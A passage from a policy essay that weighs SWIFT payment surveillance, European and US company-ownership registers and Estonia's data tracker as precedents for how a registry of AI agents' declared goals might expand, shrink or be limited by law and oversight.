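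The government would have a better argument if a law required providers to file every goal in advance. Officials could then search entries they already held, as they do with cash reports, and *Shultz* would be the closest precedent. Clara's lawyer could answer that the reports approved in *Shultz* covered abnormally large transactions, whereas a registry would cover ordinary errands, and that Powell had warned against such an extension. A court might accept that, but the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it wouldn't have stopped the newspapers that obtained 20 million ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI in a civil lawsuit.

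## Payment data and company ownership registers that grew or shrank

US bank reports have been used for a growing number of purposes over the past half century, but some other financial records are still used for only one purpose, are open to fewer readers than before, or cover fewer people. A programme for tracing terrorists' payments has apparently been used only for that purpose since 2010. European registers of company owners opened to the public and then partly closed again. The US Treasury has announced that it will delete Americans' entries from a register of company owners that began only in 2024.

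### Secret access to SWIFT messages

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. In 2005 it handled 2.5 billion messages among 7,800 institutions in more than 200 countries, according to EPIC, an American privacy group. A message can include the names, addresses, account numbers and national identification numbers of the sender and recipient.

Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT to hand over messages for what became the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. John Snow, who became Treasury Secretary in 2003, later described the orders as narrow and tied to terrorism. But by his account in Privacy International's *Pulling a Swift one?*, SWIFT said it couldn't search for individuals and offered all its transaction records instead. The government got far more than it had asked for because of how SWIFT stored its data.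 An AI provider that couldn't separate one user's instructions from everyone else's might likewise offer all of them.

The programme stayed secret until several newspapers revealed it in June 2006. Columbia Journalism Review's *Press Sheds Light on Another Secret Program* (2006) describes it as a CIA and Treasury operation. According to the New York Times report quoted in In These Times' *Now It's Bank Records Bush Has Acquired Without Warrants*, officials had relied on broad administrative subpoenas for millions of records rather than asking courts to approve searches for specific transactions.

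The New York Times's public editor, Byron Calame, first defended the paper's decision to publish, then reversed himself that October because the programme seemed to be legal in the United States and there was no evidence that anyone had misused private data. Swift noted his reasons with approval. The lack of evidence meant little at that point, because the people in the records hadn't known about the searches and so couldn't have complained.

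### What the 2010 agreement allows

Until the end of 2009, SWIFT kept its messages on two identical servers, one in the United States and one in Europe. It then divided its system into an American zone and a European one, so the US Treasury needed the EU's cooperation to obtain messages stored in Europe. This gave European politicians bargaining power that they had lacked in 2001. The European Parliament rejected the first agreement and accepted a revised one, which took effect on 1 August 2010.

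The text attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2010) contains several limits:

- The Treasury may use the messages only to fight terrorism and its financing.
- Its orders for data must be as narrow as possible and must leave out payments within the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA), the system for ordinary euro transfers.
- Europol, the EU's police agency, must check each order before SWIFT sends anything.
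- Analysts may search only for people whom existing evidence links to terrorism, and must record that link.
- The Treasury may not mine the data, profile people automatically or connect the database to another one.
- It must delete messages that no analyst has extracted within five years.

According to A-Team Insight, the agreement ran for five years and then became renewable each year, and either side could suspend it immediately if the other broke it. The Council also asked the Commission to propose, within a year, a way to extract the data in Europe. If no such European system existed after five years, the EU was supposed to consider whether to renew the agreement. The EU still has no such system, but the agreement continues, so a review date alone doesn't end a programme that both sides find useful.

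### What the joint reviews found

The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) covers December 2018 to November 2021, when Treasury analysts made 29,807 searches. The monthly average fell from 1,115 in the previous review period to 828, partly because of the pandemic.

Overseers from outside the Treasury, some appointed by SWIFT and one by the Commission, checked every search within a working day and most as they happened. They questioned 697 searches and blocked 114, or about one in 260 of all searches, because the search terms were too broad. The Treasury doesn't pass on any results until the overseers have finished checking.

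The European review team also examined 20 searches and found no violations, but that sample is too small to prove much. If 5% of searches had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would still have contained no violations about 36% of the time. The overseers' checks are much better evidence, although overseers who work inside the Treasury for years may come to share its analysts' idea of a reasonable search.

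Europol's checks look weaker. It approved all 33 of the Treasury's orders for data, usually by the next day, and never had to ask for more information. Europol also has an interest in continuing to receive the data, because it gets almost half of the leads (summaries of payments that matter to an investigation) that the searches produce. The European Commission emphasises that Europol must keep its work on threats separate from its checks.

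Europol, Eurojust (the EU's agency for prosecutors) and national authorities in Europe increased their use of the programme from about 2.5 search requests a month in the agreement's first six months to 14 a month in the latest review period. The review describes cases in which the programme's leads helped to map terrorist networks, including after an attack in Vienna.

Deletion has worked less well than oversight. In September 2020 the Treasury found that it had accidentally kept a copy of some raw data for more than five years. Analysts had never been able to search the copy, and the Treasury deleted it a week later. A larger gap is that messages count as "extracted" once analysts open them, so the five-year limit no longer applies, even though analysts close most of them after a few seconds. The reviewers received no assurance that the Treasury ever deletes these messages, but it was working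 on software to return unused ones to the ordinary pool.

People can ask, through their national data protection authority, whether the Treasury has respected their rights. Nobody did during the review period. The answer wouldn't have shown whether the database contained their payments, and few people would think to ask about a search they had no reason to suspect.

### Whether the purpose held

Use of the database appears to have remained limited to counterterrorism until at least November 2021, when the review's figures end. It is harder to tell what happened to the information after it left the database. The Treasury gives leads to other agencies and governments, often without saying that they came from SWIFT data, although it labels the reports it sends to Europol. It also sent 132 reports to countries outside the EU, and the reviewers didn't receive a list of those countries.

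The purpose could also expand if officials change what they treat as terrorism. A Treasury evaluation during the review period recommended dropping three jurisdictions from the data collection and adding three others to counter violent extremists with racial or ethnic motives. This fits the agreement, which covers violent or dangerous acts meant to intimidate a population, coerce a government or destabilise a country. Since then, the Trump administration has shifted its security priorities towards cartels, organised crime and left-wing activism, according to ICCT, a research centre in The Hague. The agreement's definition should still exclude ordinary drug trafficking and peaceful protest, but the analysts who apply it work for that administration.

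The European Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026) announces a study for an EU-wide system, to start by 2030, that would track the proceeds of organised crime as well as terrorist financing. It would aim to include cryptocurrency, online payments and SEPA transfers, which the 2010 agreement with the United States excludes. If this goes ahead, the American programme could keep to its original purpose while a second system covered many more payments and crimes. Similarly, an agent registry limited to dangerous laboratory work could be followed by a second registry with a broader purpose.

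### Europe's registers of company owners

A company's beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, possibly through a chain of other companies. Criminals can use such chains to hide money. A 2015 directive therefore required EU countries to keep registers of these owners, as Agence Europe's *Court of Justice Advocate General validates EU law on public access* explains. Authorities and banks checking their customers could read the entries, but anyone else had to show a legitimate interest. A 2018 directive removed that condition and opened part of each entry to the public.

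Two challenges to Luxembourg's company ownership register reached the EU Court of Justice, according to eucrim's *CJEU No Unrestricted Access to Data of Beneficial Owners*. In January 2022 Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella, who advised the Court on the case, considered public access valid, but on 22 November 2022 the Court struck down the requirement to let any member of the public see the information in all cases. It reasoned that an unlimited number of people could learn about an owner's finances and keep and share the information, which went further than fighting money laundering required. It also recognised that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in access.

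The ruling caused "an immense response", according to Zigo, a law lecturer in Bratislava. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens, said the ruling returned the EU to the "dark ages of dirty money". Tax Journal's *CJEU casts doubt on beneficial ownership registers* reports that the network's lead researcher, Moran Harari, complained that the Court had ignored the lessons of leaks such as the Panama Papers. Their objection has some force, because journalists may need to browse a register before they know which company to ask about.

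A 2024 directive restored the legitimate-interest test, with specific provision for journalists, researchers and civil society groups, and gave countries until July 2026 to put it into national law. Estonia's cabinet acknowledged on 19 November that the country had missed the deadline, according to *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership* (Teige, 2026). Estonia, which wants to register AI agents, still lets anyone search its business register by a person's name, four years after the Court objected to general public access. Such a search can show that two apparently unrelated companies have the same owner.

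The EU limited who can read company ownership registers, but companies still have to report their owners, and the authorities can still read the entries. A similar ruling about agents might stop Clara's husband and employer from reading a goal registry while still letting the police read it.

### An American register that lost most of its companies

The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required a wide range of businesses to report their owners to FinCEN, which also receives bank reports. Leddy writes in *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* that supporters expected the information to expose shell companies. The register wasn't public.

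In March 2025 an interim rule exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners and removed the duty to report American owners of foreign companies. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026) made the exemptions permanent. The final rule took effect on 14 August 2026, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and only about foreign individuals. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) calls the old duty a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners".

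FinCEN will also delete information about anyone it reasonably believes to be a US person, for instance because the entry is linked to an American passport or driving licence. Aschettino writes in *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting* that FinCEN will do this once, in coordination with the National Archives.

The exemption for domestic companies may not last. Congress hasn't repealed the act, states are challenging the Treasury's rule in court, and Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* warns that the rule is "not necessarily" the end of the matter. But because the Treasury deleted the data, a future government would have to collect it again, and owners would notice. If the Treasury had kept the data, a later administration could have reopened the register without asking owners for anything. A goal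 registry that shut down would protect its former users much better if it also erased their entries.

### Six features of the four cases

The table compares these cases with US bank reporting.

| Feature | US bank reports | SWIFT programme since 2010 | EU ownership registers | US ownership register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Central storage | One federal database | One Treasury database with selected types of message | National registers | One federal database |
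| Ease of adding a use | Easy; official guidance may be enough | Hard; the EU and the US must both agree | Fairly hard; it takes new legislation, which courts can strike down | Fairly hard; Congress would have to amend the act |
| Secrecy of searches | Customers don't learn of them | The people searched don't learn of them, but overseers see them all | Varies; under the new rules, owners could learn that a journalist had looked | Owners don't learn of them |
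| Independent review | Audits from time to time | Overseers can block any search | Courts | Courts and audits |
| Expiry dates | None for cash reports until 2024 | Five years for messages nobody has extracted | Some years after a company closes | A single deletion of Americans' data |
| Outcome | More reports, readers and purposes | Same purpose, more European use | More readers, then fewer | Far fewer companies and owners |

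All four cases have named records and central storage, though the European registers are central only within each country, so neither feature can explain the different outcomes. Secrecy doesn't explain them either. Searches of the bank reports and the SWIFT messages were both hidden from the people concerned, but only the bank reports came to be used for new purposes.

Of the features compared, how easily officials could add a new use best matches which systems grew. Bank reports spread furthest, and officials could add readers and uses without a new law. Arizona's database of money transfers spread in the same way. The SWIFT programme, where two governments must agree to any new purpose, kept its existing one. But SWIFT also has the strictest independent review and the clearest expiry dates, so it is impossible to tell which of the three mattered most. Four cases are too few to separate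 the effects of six yes-or-no features, which can combine in 64 ways.

Whether people knew about the reporting may matter as much as what the table covers. Company owners had to file reports themselves, so they knew about the registers and could complain, lobby or sue. Bank customers rarely see the reports about them, and most people whose payments pass through SWIFT have never heard of the Treasury's programme. Politics also affected the results, since the administration that cut the ownership register was finding new uses for bank reports at the same time.

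These cases can't show how often registers expand. They are well known because something dramatic happened to them, while registers that keep their original purpose attract little attention. Suppose 20 out of 100 registers expand, and journalists investigate half of those but only 5% of the rest. They would write about ten registers that expanded and four that didn't, so a reader would conclude that 71% of registers expand, not 20%. Secrecy could bias the count the other way, since the public didn't know about the SWIFT programme for nearly five years.

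The cases show that expansion isn't inevitable and that a register can grow in one respect while shrinking in another. A law that fixes only who must register therefore still allows more people to read the register and use it for more purposes.

### How agent registries differ

A declared goal describes something the user hasn't done yet, whereas payment messages and ownership records describe transfers already ordered and companies that already exist. Other agencies therefore have a strong argument for access to declared goals, because each can claim that knowing a user's plan would have let it prevent some harm. A benefits office could ask to see who was preparing a false claim, and a border agency could ask to see who was planning to overstay a visa.

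Personal agents' goals also cover more parts of people's lives than financial records do. An ownership register helps with tax and fraud investigations but contains nothing about anyone's health, religion or marriage, so few agencies have a use for it. Nearly every agency would have a use for a registry of personal agents' goals, so the pressure to add uses would probably be stronger than in any of the four financial cases.

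The SWIFT programme is also a poor precedent for screening. Its analysts start with a suspect and look for that person's payments, and the agreement forbids automated profiling and filtering. Running software over every declared goal to find the dangerous ones would be the kind of filtering the agreement prohibits. The programme is a better model for tracing an agent after an attack, when investigators already have an identifier and a reason to look it up.

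Other differences make an agent registry less worrying. It might hold very little data, like Estonia's planned register of agent codes, and so serve only a few purposes. A voluntary registry could also shrink if people stopped trusting it, whereas people can escape cash reporting only by avoiding large cash transactions. But registration would not really be voluntary if banks and travel sites turned away unregistered agents.

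How a registry collects data could also affect how long it lasts. If users had to fill in a form for every task, many would be annoyed, and politicians might abolish the registry, as the Treasury did with most ownership reports. If providers copied the instructions automatically, users would have much less to complain about, even though the registry would hold more information about them.

### Legal limits on purpose

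European data protection law requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to reuse it in incompatible ways. However, a legislature can authorise further uses for policing or national security if they are necessary and proportionate, so a later law can loosen a purpose limit set by an ordinary law. The SWIFT agreement is harder to change because neither side can rewrite it alone. The Court's ownership ruling is harder still to change because it rests on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

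A purpose limit also needs someone to enforce it. The SWIFT software won't run a search until the analyst has entered a reason linking it to terrorism. An overseer who doesn't work for the Treasury then reads every reason and can refuse the search. Arizona also asked its database users for a reason, but didn't have an outsider read every one.

That would be practical for an agent registry with a few hundred searches a month, but it would take a huge number of overseers at the scale of bank reporting, which has 64 million searches a year. The registry would therefore have to be designed to keep the number of searches small.

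The purpose has to be specific enough to enforce. The agreement defines "terrorism", a contested word, by the kind of act and its aim. "AI safety" could mean preventing an engineered pandemic, a stock market crash, a phishing email or an agent that gives bad medical advice. An overseer couldn't block many searches under a purpose that broad. A law could instead list the tasks it covers and require a vote in parliament for each addition.

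### Estonia's data tracker

Besides relying on overseers, people can check searches of their own records. Since 2017 Estonians have been able to see online which state bodies have viewed their data. The service, called the data tracker, covers 22 databases, and agencies take part voluntarily. A bill that the government has approved but parliament has not yet passed would extend it to about 300 databases, including those of the police and the Internal Security Service, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026).

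Liisa Pakosta, the minister for justice and digital affairs, says the tracker has helped to identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. People can often recognise an improper search more easily than an auditor can. A woman who sees that a police officer viewed her file the day after she left him can suspect misuse without knowing the database's rules. Nobody used the access right in the SWIFT agreement. The tracker avoids that right's weakness because people can see searches without first suspecting one.

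If the tracker covered Estonia's register of agent codes, people could see who had looked up their agents. This would be less helpful if software screened every entry, because a daily scan would add 365 views a year to each person's list and make the few that mattered hard to find. The tracker could describe such scans in a general notice and list only the times an official opened a record or the software flagged one.

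The tracker can't stop a search or prevent parliament from approving a new use. If a benefits office gained lawful access to the agent register, its searches would appear on the list, but people would have no right to refuse them. The list might still help them organise against the change, as company owners did.

Notifying people of searches can also tip off criminals. Under Estonia's planned rules for company ownership, an owner could learn that a journalist had checked their records, but not the journalist's name. An owner hiding stolen money might then move it. For surveillance, Pakosta says people will be notified only after the proceedings have ended. An investigation can last for years, so a registry law would need to specify who may delay a notice and for how long. Otherwise an agency could keep a search secret indefinitely by never closing the case.
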